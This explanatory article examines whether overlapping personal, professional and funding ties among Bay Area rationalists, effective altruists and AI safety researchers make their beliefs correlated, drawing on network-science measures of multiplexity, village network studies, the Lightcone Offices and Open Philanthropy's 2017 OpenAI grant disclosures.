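# Overlapping personal, professional and funding ties among Bay Area rationalists and AI safety researchers, and the correlation of their beliefs

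## The community and the claim about its beliefs

Three groups of people concerned with the risks of advanced AI overlap in the San Francisco Bay Area. The rationalist community grew up around the internet forum LessWrong and the blogs that preceded it. Its members try to reason more clearly, and many worry about what AI might do. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and give money or working time to them. AI safety is a research field aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in the Bay Area belong to two of these groups and some to all three, and they often share homes, friends, employers and funders. Critics suspect that these ties make them agree with one another more than the evidence warrants.

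### Three communities, partly the same people

Much of this history begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009. The AI news outlet Transformer reported in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many of today's prominent safety researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a MIRI spin-off, has taught reasoning workshops since 2012.

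Early effective altruists mostly cared about malaria bednets, deworming programmes and kidney donation. The movement now directs tens of billions of dollars in grants, and AI is among its top concerns. Transformer, which discloses that it gets most of its funding from an EA-linked donor, notes that EA accounts for a small part of all global health work but dominates AI safety. An effective altruist can therefore spend a career on vaccines without meeting a safety researcher, but safety researchers at non-profits very often depend on EA-linked money.

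The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 others in 2025, up from 400 altogether in 2022. Until recently most academics kept away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that they had dismissed the subject as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to how people feel about a religious recruiter. Saphra now calls safety a hot topic among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years. So the field contains a growing number of people with no history in rationalism or effective altruism. Many LessWrong readers, meanwhile, neither consider themselves effective altruists nor work on AI.

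### How the Bay Area became their hub

Most of the founding organisations began outside the Bay Area, with the exception of CFAR. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, moved there in February 2005, according to the wiki on LessWrong. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was important in early EA, finished its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours arrived in 2016 and left for Britain in 2019.

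*An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, written in the summer of 2022 by two members of the East Bay EA group, attributes the community's location to "founders' effects", meaning that a few early organisations settled in the area and later ones followed. Readers objected that GiveWell and MIRI had moved to be near their funders, so "funders' effects" would be a better name. The guide now includes both terms. The correction is somewhat relevant to the argument, because a hub that formed around donors would have had money and work tied together from its first years.

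Industry is the other part of the answer. Google, Meta, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley were doing AI research nearby. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic there in 2021. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, and its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) had room for about 250 invited guests. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a chart of the field's research directions over time, shows the first technical ones clustering between 2015 and 2017, by which time MIRI had been in the Bay Area for a decade. The chart reflects which events its compiler collected, so the order is more reliable than the counts.

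In 2022 Berkeley had the technical research groups, including MIRI, CHAI and Redwood Research, as well as CFAR and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. San Francisco had the AI companies, GiveWell and the largest EA-linked funder, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to the guide, rationalists and effective altruists overlapped far more in Berkeley than in any other EA community. It described most people in Berkeley as believing in short timelines or taking extinction risk very seriously, and warned newcomers of a "doom-y" mood. San Francisco had fewer rationalists and a broader mix of professions, though people moved freely between the two cities.

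Newcomers still arrive through organised routes. Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley, says in a job advertisement, *Research Program Coordinator*, that more than 200 people from dozens of AI safety organisations attend each week. That is equal to almost a fifth of the field as counted above, although Constellation's visitors include people from government and industry whom the field count may leave out. Constellation also runs fellowships that bring researchers to Berkeley for months at a time. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, also opened an office in San Francisco, and gave hiring and closer contact with researchers as its reasons in *Announcing our San Francisco office*.

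All three communities extend beyond the Bay Area. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities found in *EA Survey 2024* that 5.7% of respondents lived in the Bay Area and 6.7% in London, and that most lived outside the major hubs. The Bay Area's share has been lower in recent surveys than in early ones. According to *The SF Bay Area*, a page on LessWrong's sister site the AI Alignment Forum that was last revised in September 2020, Covid-19 had scattered many residents by then.

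Outsiders can easily confuse this community with a larger local scene. The economics blogger Noah Smith described that scene in *AI Techies!*, an essay written soon after the release of ChatGPT, as perhaps a few thousand young people in and around San Francisco, many in group houses, loosely gathered around the AI industry. He portrayed effective altruists as amateur philosophers on its fringes. His observations about start-up founders and investors cannot be assumed to apply to safety researchers in Berkeley.

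### Timelines, alignment difficulty and strategy

The suspicion of excessive agreement concerns three kinds of view.

Timelines are a person's estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. They correspond to the first part of "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", which is how Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, recalled his team there summing up the hypotheses it was investigating (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, within a couple of years. Smith, at the other end, wrote that he did not believe the AI crowd was "building a god", or that its members would be the only people with jobs in twenty years. These are answers to somewhat different questions. Timelines are often hard to compare for this reason, since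 two people who name different years may only have different abilities in mind.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, think it so hard that human extinction is the default result of building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. Leaders of AI companies also warn of catastrophe, but they tell the public that their own safety research will let them build a benevolent version whose benefits will be worth the risk. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". Whatever the leaders' motive, their position implies that a company can solve alignment while it competes.

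Strategy is what a person thinks should be done about AI risk. Carlsmith left the funder in the autumn of 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. The same essay set out his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies. A year later, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that effective altruism had grown too close to those companies and that "humanists" should take the lead instead.

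The three kinds of view influence one another, but none determines the others. Someone who expects AGI in two years and thinks alignment is very hard may want a pause, or may conclude that there is only time for work inside the companies. Timelines also affect how researchers check each other's work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, told Transformer that people with very short timelines may feel they cannot stand around writing papers. If so, they send less of their work to reviewers outside the community, and their belief in short timelines gets less outside scrutiny, as does the rest of their work.

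### The claim in four premises

Transformer warned that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, the result is "an intellectual bubble where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". The article also quotes researchers who examined studies of "scheming", the pursuit of hidden goals by AI systems. They wrote that those studies come mostly from a few authors who appear on paper after paper and all belong to one "tight-knit community".

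The worry runs several assertions together. Separated, they are these:

1. The ties overlap. Many people who work on AI safety in the Bay Area have more than one kind of connection to each other, for instance as housemates and as colleagues.
2. The views are correlated. Knowing what one person thinks about timelines, alignment difficulty or strategy helps to predict what the people around them think.
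3. The overlap causes part of that correlation.
4. Agreement that comes about in this way counts for less than the number of people agreeing suggests.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Colleagues who live together can disagree about AI for years, so overlapping ties do not guarantee correlated views. Correlated views also need not come from the ties. People who already expected AI soon may have moved to Berkeley for that reason, or everyone may have separately reached the same view after seeing the same model releases.

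The step from the third premise to the fourth is easier to miss. Suppose a researcher hears a new argument for short timelines from her flatmate, spends a month trying to refute it, and ends up convinced. The tie caused her agreement, but her agreement still gives an outsider some evidence, because she might have found a flaw. If she had taken her flatmate's figure on trust, her agreement would add no evidence. If ten researchers give the same date, and eight of them copied it from the ninth, they have made only two estimates between them.

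The community's agreement can deserve less weight as evidence even when the third premise fails. If an institute hires only people who already think alignment is hard, its staff will all agree on that because of how they were hired, even if no one influenced anyone. Showing that people chose their friends and employers by their beliefs therefore answers the charge of influence, but it doesn't make each person's agreement count as separate evidence. The fourth premise also does not imply that the shared views are wrong. Smith, who found "a whole package of fairly standard beliefs" in the San Francisco scene, allowed that any of them might be largely true, but thought they served to give people a sense of purpose whether or not they were.

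The second premise, that the community's beliefs are correlated, needs a comparison group, which people who make the claim seldom supply. Elsey and Moss found that respondents to *EA Survey 2024* in Britain put relatively more weight on AI risk than those in the United States. Only about one in six of the American respondents lived in the Bay Area, so the comparison is weak evidence about Berkeley itself, but it does make it harder to attribute concern about AI to Berkeley's group houses.

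The reasons for the surge of young researchers into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network, are disputed. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. That explanation is about influence through money and employment. Saphra and a co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, gave a more ordinary explanation for the academics who joined in: students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. Both accounts could be right, since incentives can change what people work on without changing what they believe. The enthusiasm could also fade, as Google DeepMind was already pulling back from some of its own interpretability work when the Transformer article came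 out.

### What there is to go on

Surveys, including the regular EA surveys, are the best source on the views themselves. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes separate surveys of effective altruists and alignment researchers, and its team published the anonymised answers. The team promised charities $40 for each eligible response and gave away more than $10,000, which implies at least 250 respondents. Anonymous answers can show that a group agrees, but not whether the people who agree live together. Elsey and Moss also caution that a hub's share of EA survey responses may partly reflect how hard local organisers pressed people to take part.

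The firmest evidence for the ties is what organisations publish about themselves. For example, Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, and Transformer counted more than $205 million of them since January 2024 for work on "navigating transformative AI". Such records show who funds whom, but not who is friends with whom or what grantees believed before they received the money.

First-hand accounts fill some of that gap. Insiders see more than outside observers do, but they also have loyalties that outsiders lack. The Berkeley guide is candid about the local culture, but it is four years old and gives the impressions of two people who had chosen to live there. Carlsmith wrote that he spoke only for himself, but he showed his essay to the communications staff of both his old and his new employer before he published it.

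Researchers have measured social influence much more carefully in other populations, where they could record who knew whom and follow the same people over time. Those studies can show what effects overlapping ties can have, but not whether they have those effects in Berkeley. Answering that directly would require a full network map that lists the people, every kind of tie between them, and their views at several dates. The EA survey, the Berkeley guide and Transformer's article cite no such map. *A genealogy of AI safety* charts the field, but it traces how research directions grew out of earlier ones and leaves out the ties between the people who pursued them.

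## What a multiplex tie is and how it is measured

The first premise, that the community's ties overlap, is a claim about multiplex ties. Two people have a multiplex tie if they are linked in more than one way, as housemates are when they are also colleagues. Network researchers call all the links of one kind in a group a layer, such as all its housing links or all its funding links, so a multiplex tie spans more than one layer.

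### From social circles to layers

The German sociologist Georg Simmel described the idea before the current vocabulary existed, in a chapter of his 1908 *Sociology* called "The intersection of social circles." According to Spykman's *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, Simmel argued that people once belonged to a single narrow corporation that absorbed their whole personality and demanded exclusive loyalty. In the Middle Ages some people also belonged to larger associations, but these circles were concentric, so a merchant took part in the Hanseatic League through his town rather than as an individual. A modern association involves only one side of a person and leaves them free to join others. Each added circle fixes their social position more exactly, like another coordinate on a map.

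According to *Intersectional Individuality* (2016), Simmel saw the growing complexity of these intersections as a sign of advancing civilisation. According to LSU's teaching summary, *Georg Simmel's Theory of Intersecting Social Circles*, people whose circles overlap heavily meet the same faces in every group, their roles reinforce each other and they may feel pressure to conform, while people whose circles hardly overlap may feel free but isolated. A researcher who lives, works and spends her weekends with the same dozen people in Berkeley is in some ways closer to Simmel's older arrangement than most of her neighbours are, although, unlike the Hanseatic merchant, she chose each of her circles.

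Social scientists were diagramming such overlaps by the 1930s. *Multilayer Networks* (Kivelä, Arenas and colleagues, 2013) cites diagrams from that decade showing six kinds of interaction among 14 people in a bank-wiring room, a workshop for telephone equipment.

The anthropologist Max Gluckman saw what happens to overlapping ties in a quarrel when he sat in the courts of the Barotse, who lived on the flood plain of the Upper Zambezi. In *Natural Justice in Africa*, Gluckman (1964) explained that African tribesmen farmed, raised children, practised politics and worshipped with largely the same relatives, so breaking the rules in one activity disturbed the rest. In one case, a headman's son seduced his cousin's wife and failed to pay the damages a court had awarded. The cousin and his two brothers left the village and built homes nearby. Under Barotse law, anyone who left a village lost the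 right to its land, and the headman's son began working their gardens and taking the fruit from their trees. A dispute about adultery had become one about housing and then about food. The judges upheld the land rule but used it to get the brothers to move back, and they lectured everyone involved on how relatives should treat each other.

Network researchers have since made the notion precise by counting how many of a chosen set of layers two people share. A pair that shares none has no tie, a pair that shares exactly one has a simplex tie, and a pair that shares two or more has a multiplex tie. The more general framework of Kivelä and colleagues consists of a set of people, a set of layers, a record of who is present in which layer, and the links themselves. It can also include time as a further dimension, so a researcher can record whether two people were friends before they became colleagues.

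The record of who is present in each layer matters because it affects the averages. A donor in London, for example, does not belong in a map of Berkeley housing, and adding her as a resident with no housemates artificially lowers the average number of housemates. Kivelä and colleagues warn that padding a layer in this way can produce highly misleading averages.

### Strong ties, dense groups and people who merely agree

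Several other things resemble a multiplex tie, and critics of the community often mention them together. Four cases help to separate them.

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defined the strength of a tie as a combination of time, emotional intensity, intimacy and mutual services. Some anthropologists had treated multiplexity as a mark of a strong tie. Granovetter agreed that most multiplex ties would be strong, but added that a tie with only one kind of content can be strong too. Suppose one partner in a close couple works on AI safety and the other teaches in a primary school. If they live together, and the friendship layer includes romantic partners, they share two layers and their tie is multiplex. If they live apart, they share only one layer, though they may be just as close. Their tie doesn't connect anyone's private life to the AI safety field in either case. A count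 of ties in the Bay Area should therefore record which layers each pair shares as well as how many, because the suspicion is mainly about pairs who combine a personal link with work or money.

A funder and a grantee who never meet have a simplex tie. UC San Diego's *Competing Loyalties, & Cross Cutting Ties* (2006) lists donor and recipient among its standard examples of simplex relationships, along with buyer and seller. The tie is simplex however important it is, even if the grantee's job next year depends on the grant. It becomes multiplex if the two also become friends.

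The third case is a team of ten who are only colleagues. Everyone works with everyone else, so all 45 possible pairs have a link. Network researchers would call the team perfectly dense, because density is the share of possible links that exist. But every tie is simplex, because multiplexity depends on how many kinds of link each pair has, and these pairs have only one. The repeated co-authorship in studies of scheming, which Transformer reported, is likewise evidence of density in the work layer, and by itself it doesn't show who lives with whom.

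Finally, a multiplex tie is different from an echo chamber, a setting in which people mostly hear opinions they already hold. Two strangers with identical views on AI may be in the same echo chamber because they read the same blogs, even though they have no tie. Housemates who work together and argue about AI timelines have a multiplex tie without being in an echo chamber. Ties can arise through selection, which means forming or keeping ties with people who already share one's views, as when one of the strangers moves to Berkeley to work with the other because they agree. Many multiplex ties form for other reasons, such as finding an affordable room in a shared house.

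The analyst has to record ties without looking at people's views. If the definition of a close tie required two people to think alike, ties and beliefs would be correlated automatically, and the second and third premises could not be false.

### A score for overlap

The economists Arun Chandrasekhar, Vasu Chaudhary, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson proposed a simple measure, the multiplexing score, in *Multiplexing in Networks and Diffusion* (2025). A person's score is the fraction of layers they share with each contact, averaged over all their contacts. A contact is anyone with whom they share at least one layer.

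Suppose that an imaginary researcher has three contacts, and that the layers are home, friendship, work and funding:

| Contact | Home | Friendship | Work | Funding | Fraction shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4/4 = 1 |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| C | no | no | yes | no | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Her score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. The lowest possible score is 0.25, because every contact shares at least one of the four layers, and the highest is 1. In the slides *Multiplexing and Diffusion*, the same economists compare someone who has different friends for work, dinner, loans and advice with someone who does everything with one friend. The first person scores 0.25 if each friend serves only one purpose, and the second scores 1.

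The score could mislead someone who applied it to the Bay Area, because it gives every contact equal weight and so acquaintances dilute it. If the researcher in the example gains seven work-only contacts at a workshop, her score drops to 0.35, although her existing ties haven't changed. Chandrasekhar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data, where households with more connections had lower scores. A well-known researcher with hundreds of professional contacts could have a low score and still share a house, an employer and a funder with her five closest friends. It would be sensible to report the number of multiplex contacts next to the score.

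The score also depends on the list of layers. If an analyst adds a fifth layer for worship, and the person being scored worships with none of her three contacts, her score falls from 0.58 to 0.47. So researchers can compare scores only between people they asked about the same layers. The economists call their measure one of many possible ones.

Other measures start from the layers instead of the person. *Multiplexity*, a methods note from the University of North Carolina, takes two kinds of tie and sorts every pair of people into those who have both, only one or neither. Suppose that in a group of 50 people, which contains 1,225 pairs, 50 pairs live together and 100 work together, including 20 that do both. The simplest measure in the note, the Russell and Rao coefficient, is the share of all pairs who have both ties. Here it is under 2%, but only because most pairs have no tie of any sort.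 The correlation between the two layers, about 0.24, is more informative. It reflects that 20 pairs have both ties, when only about four would by chance if work and housing were unrelated.

Ordinary significance tests do not work on such data, because each person appears in many pairs. In the alternative UNC describes, the analyst keeps one layer fixed, imagines shuffling the names in the other, and checks whether the real number of matches is larger than shuffling would produce. This test would suit a field as small as AI safety, where some people will live with a colleague just because there are few people to choose from.

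### What 143 villages show about proxies

The best data on how layers relate to each other come from India. Chandrasekhar and colleagues used surveys of 143 villages in the state of Karnataka, with nearly 30,000 households in total. In 75 of the villages, researchers had asked about seven kinds of tie: who visited whom, who lent kerosene and rice, who gave advice, who helped with important decisions, who would lend 50 rupees for a day, who went to temple together, and who would help in a medical emergency. In the other 68, they had asked about four broadly similar kinds.

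Most pairs of layers had a correlation above 0.5, though temple visits were less closely related to the rest. When two layers are sparse and about the same size, a correlation of 0.5 means that roughly half of the pairs connected by one kind of tie are also connected by the other. The layers therefore overlapped heavily, but not enough to reconstruct one reliably from another.

Researchers who have no data on relationships often use belonging to the same subcaste or living close by as a proxy. The economists also tested these two proxies and found that both were almost uncorrelated with the ties villagers reported. Caste fails as a proxy because it predicts far too many ties. In the 75 villages, the average household shared a subcaste with 68 others but had advice ties with only about six. Even if all six belonged to the same subcaste, only about 9% of same-caste pairs would have been advice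 pairs. The economists point out that villagers may still strongly prefer their own caste when they choose whom to deal with.

The Bay Area counterparts of these shortcuts, a Berkeley address and a label such as "rationalist" or "effective altruist", are poor evidence that two particular people have a tie. Among 200 of the people who visit the Constellation workspace each week, there are 19,900 possible pairs. If each person worked closely with ten others in that group, a guess for illustration, 1,000 pairs would have a work tie. Assuming a work tie between any two of them would then be wrong about 95% of the time, and assuming they were friends or housemates would be wrong even more often.

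The finding concerns distances within a village of about 200 households, which are short, so living in Berkeley instead of London may still affect whom one knows. Sharing a house also differs from living in the same city because it is itself a link in the home layer. The village correlations don't cover that layer, because they treat each household as a single unit and so leave out ties between people who live together.

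Layers may also differ in how much they depend on each other. Nakis, Lehmann and Christakis (2026), in *Modeling roles and trade-offs in multiplex networks*, analysed 176 networks with social, health and economic layers from villages in western Honduras. Accounting for connections between layers improved their predictions most for social ties, while health and economic ties depended more on individual status and behaviour. If something similar holds in California, funding links may follow friendships less closely than housing links do, so a map of friendships would be a weak substitute for grant records.

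In Karnataka, women's networks had clearly higher scores than men's. Chandrasekhar and colleagues think a plausible cause is that women there often marry into another village, move into the husband's home and have to rebuild their social lives through his relatives. Someone who moves to Berkeley for a fellowship and finds her room, her friends and her next job through it is in a milder version of the same position. If they are right, much of the overlap could come from people arriving somewhere new with few other contacts, even if nobody sought out people who think alike.

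### What a count of layers misses

Mapping every layer of ties in the Bay Area would not necessarily show who depends on whom. In the village data, a tie exists if either household named the other, so every tie is recorded as mutual. In another of Gluckman's cases, a new headman sued to stop his sisters and their sons from using the village's fish dams unless they moved into his village. His villagers had more fishing sites than they could use, and the judges agreed that his relatives had done nothing wrong, but the head of the court confirmed that the dams legally belonged to the headman's title. The head of the court also warned him that the court would give the title to someone else if he was not generous. The headman and his nephews were tied by both kinship and fishing, but only he could threaten to take the fishing away. Similarly, a grantmaker and a friend she funds are tied by both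 friendship and funding, but only she can end the grant.

Counting layers also ignores the intensity of each tie. Two colleagues who email once a month share one layer, as do two who have sat side by side for five years. Adding a single score for strength would not fully fix this. Northwestern's *Multidimensional Understanding of Tie Strength* summarises a study that split tie strength in an email network into capacity, frequency and redundancy, and found that the three were not highly correlated. A person's most frequent contact may therefore not be their strongest tie in other respects.

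The count also doesn't measure motives, which are harder to judge when roles overlap. UC San Diego gives the example of a Tokyo industrialist who appoints his nephew to run the Paris branch. People suspect favouritism even if the nephew is a genius. Similarly, when a researcher agrees with a housemate who is also her manager, it is hard for an outsider to tell why, and the researcher herself may not be sure how much of her agreement is loyalty.

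The most serious omission is whether a person can leave one relationship and keep the others. Under the Barotse rule, moving house meant losing one's gardens. Two researchers might each live with a colleague, but one found the flat on her own and later recommended her flatmate for a job, while the other has a room that comes with her position. Both pairs share home and work, and each contributes 0.5 to a four-layer score, but only the second researcher loses her home if she resigns. Engineers have a separate name for systems connected in this way, which Kivelä and colleagues call interdependent networks. A failure in one network can set off failures in another. A survey would have to ask people about such dependence directly, for instance whether they would have to move out if they left their job.

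## Where housing, friendship, work and funding overlap

The public record covers grants and offices, which leave paperwork, much better than friendships and shared homes, which usually get into print only when someone decides to mention them. The sources also date from different years. The best account of one close set of ties is from 2017, the fullest descriptions of Berkeley's group houses and shared offices are from 2022 and early 2023, and the funding figures are from the autumn of 2026.

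### Homes

Much of the shared housing is due to high rent. In the summer of 2022, a single room within fifteen minutes' walk of downtown Berkeley cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, while someone willing to share a bedroom paid $900 to $1,200. According to the newcomers' guide that gave these prices, people generally lived in group houses or flats of three to nine. The two main shared offices for AI safety work were both downtown, so researchers who wanted to walk to work looked for rooms in the same small area as their colleagues. Two group houses also held monthly dinners that were on the local EA group's calendar.

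Many people in the region live in group houses without having anything to do with AI safety. Ruiz and You, in *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (2024), interviewed more than a dozen residents and leaders of San Francisco's group houses, and attributed the houses partly to very high rents and partly to the city's old Victorian mansions with many bedrooms. One shared spreadsheet tracked 50 houses, ranging from co-operatives with chore schedules to residencies for start-up founders, and one network included a home for people raising foster children together. A high rate of shared housing among safety researchers would therefore not set them apart from their neighbours. It would be more useful to know how many of them live with a colleague, a funder or a grantee, but the article doesn't report this.

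Some houses let a prospective member sublet for up to a few months before the residents vote on whether the person can stay. If the residents vote partly on whether the newcomer shares their views, housemates will agree on a lot before they have influenced each other. But the vote could just as well depend on practical matters, such as whether the newcomer washes the dishes.

Housing ties also change as people get older. Thomas Schulz, who founded a set of San Francisco flats for ambitious people working on AI, told Ruiz and You that at 27 he had lost interest in large group houses and now had an ordinary flat-share. Other organisers wanted private homes around a common garden, so that they could start families without giving up their friends. A map of who lived with whom in 2022 would probably be badly out of date, especially for the senior people whose opinions have the most influence.

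### Friends and partners

Friendship is harder to document. The same guide described house parties, climbing trips and dinners, and warned that newcomers who knew nobody could struggle to get started. Some people used a website to mark the Facebook friends they wanted to date or get to know better, and it notified both people if the interest was mutual. The guide also warned that the area's concentration of funders and EA organisations produced social dynamics that newcomers might not notice.

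According to the guide, many people in the local EA and rationalist communities were polyamorous, meaning that they had or were open to more than one romantic relationship at a time. Fifty monogamous people can form at most 25 couples, but fifty people can have many more romantic ties if some of them have several partners. This makes it more likely that a given colleague is also a partner, or a partner's partner. The guide includes no numbers, so it is unclear how much more likely this is in practice.

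Some friendships are older than the organisations that now employ the friends. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retold a story from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. As doctoral students, Kaplan and Dario Amodei shared a car to an event for holders of an academic fellowship and spent the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. They later founded Anthropic with five other people. They shared this interest years before they worked at Anthropic, so the job cannot have caused it. This is one anecdote that a founder told long afterwards, but it illustrates why the order of events matters when explaining why two colleagues agree.

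### The Lightcone Offices and what followed

Where people worked is much better documented. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on extinction risks, effective altruism and rationality. It closed the office in March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone, explains why and includes the messages they had sent to the office's members that January.

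By their estimate, 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and people who came to parties. The whole AI safety field had only about 400 full-time staff in 2022, so many of these people must not have been full-time safety researchers. In the summer of 2022, about 140 people had access and about 40 came in any given week. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR, which does technical safety research; AI Impacts, which studies the likely course and effects of AI; and the start-up Encultured. Participants in MATS, the mentoring programme for new researchers, came for two and a half months at a time.

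Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink cost $35,000, and contractors cost about $5,000. The total was nearly $800 a month for each person with access, or $2,750 for each of the 40 or so who came in a typical week. A desk there was a substantial benefit for a researcher living on a grant.

Pace also described how Lightcone decided whom to let in. People could get in by doing work that the Lightcone team respected, or by being in good standing in the EA community, which they could show through signs such as widely read research or major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading EA donor until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Pace wrote that good standing had dominated many of his choices over the previous year. A grant from either funder therefore helped its recipient get a desk and, with it, new colleagues.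 The admissions policy was thus one reason the layers overlapped at the Lightcone Offices, whereas researchers studying the Indian villages could see the overlap but mostly had to guess at the reasons for it.

Working in the same building did not necessarily make people close. Pace thought that members had invested little in one another, partly because the office left out other areas of their lives, such as socialising. He had seen few new collaborations except between people who already had a long history together. He was an organiser explaining why he wanted to stop, so he had reason to dwell on disappointments, and in the same set of messages he said that he had made many new friends there. Still, his account suggests that the strongest collaborations came from ties that members had before they joined.

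Constellation, the other large shared office, took more staff from organisations and fewer independent researchers. In July 2022 it hosted people from the two main funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, which was Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body. It also hosted people from MIRI, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone, which are non-profits that depend on grants. The office provided meals, so grantmakers and applicants could meet over lunch without arranging it.

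Lightcone said it closed the offices mainly because it had lost trust in the wider community. Habryka had come to doubt that the EA and AI safety world was doing good, and the collapse of FTX strengthened his doubts. He also described social pressures around the offices. Lightcone then focused on Lighthaven, a conference venue in a former Berkeley inn. In early 2025, a reader asked how this differed from the project Lightcone had just disowned. The team replied that Lighthaven mostly hosts events and charges for them, and that it is less insular, with large events for neighbouring communities. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff, had a permanent place there, compared with more than 100 at the old offices.

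Because Lighthaven charges for its space, it probably creates fewer ties of dependence than the Lightcone Offices did, even though the same people may gather there. People who pay for a conference room can book another one elsewhere, whereas a free desk leaves its user dependent on the provider's goodwill. Much of the overlap through work has moved to other shared offices, since FAR opened a coworking space in Berkeley and Constellation is still running.

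### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The most detailed published example of overlapping ties between particular people concerns a single grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work.

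In the "Relationship disclosures" section of its page on a grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy reported that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were therefore housemates and future brothers-in-law, one advised the other, and Karnofsky ran the organisation that was about to fund Amodei's employer. They were linked in all four layers. Karnofsky and Christiano were linked in at least three, since the disclosure covers their shared home, the advisory work and the grant, but not friendship. The funding link is less direct than the others because the money went to OpenAI, not to either researcher personally.

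Open Philanthropy argued that these ties would help the grant succeed. It expected the two organisations' shared location in San Francisco and the existing informal relationships between some of their staff to "contribute to productive communication". Communication was central to the case for the grant because Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the research the money would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

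The argument is partly reasonable. People who know each other well can raise awkward subjects sooner, and a board member who is a stranger to the staff may hear only what management chooses to tell him. But Open Philanthropy also said the partnership was promising because the two organisations combined shared values with different starting assumptions and biases. It meant differences with OpenAI's leadership, while the personal ties it disclosed were with two researchers who already advised it and were presumably among the people at OpenAI least likely to surprise it.

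Open Philanthropy wanted to become closely involved with an organisation that was explicitly working towards transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description, based "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. It didn't say how many other advisers it had, or which of them it had asked about this. The two researchers may have stayed out of the discussion, or they may have been right about OpenAI's importance, as later events suggest. Still, an outsider who treated Open Philanthropy's high opinion of OpenAI and the OpenAI researchers' own opinion as independent might have been counting the same opinion twice.

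The page also records a disagreement that had faded. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it stressed distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. By March 2017, OpenAI had published material that allowed for keeping some breakthroughs secure, and Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. It did not explain the change. The advisers could have argued for it inside OpenAI, or OpenAI's leaders could have changed their minds without influence from the funder's friends. Critics attribute this kind of convergence to overlapping ties, but the page does not establish the cause, even though the ties are public.

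### What funders disclose

From August 2017, five months after it published that disclosure, Open Philanthropy generally left personal relationships out of its public grant pages, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It also removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website. The policy explains that Open Philanthropy's thinking about which information was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few where the relationship was already under public discussion or was important for understanding the grant.

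The OpenAI page is one of a larger set of grant pages that disclosed relationships, and Open Philanthropy kept only the exceptions, so the page is neither typical nor unique. When a later grant page mentions no relationships, readers cannot conclude whether any existed.

In the same policy, Open Philanthropy argued that banning grants that involve a personal connection would make it pass over some of its best opportunities. Grant investigators, the staff who examine and recommend proposals, often have long experience and strong connections in their fields, so they sometimes know the applicants. Instead of a ban, Open Philanthropy required investigators to disclose relevant relationships internally, and the people who approved the grants took those relationships into account.

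Critics within effective altruism objected that this arrangement leaves outsiders with nothing to check. They pointed out that the public might never hear of the connection if a case like the OpenAI grant came up again. They also noted that staff with conflicts of interest did not automatically have to withdraw. One critic asked whether a stricter policy would have changed decisions about OpenAI, and whether for better or worse. Others defended the privacy argument, saying it is unfair to publicise someone's relationship without their consent.

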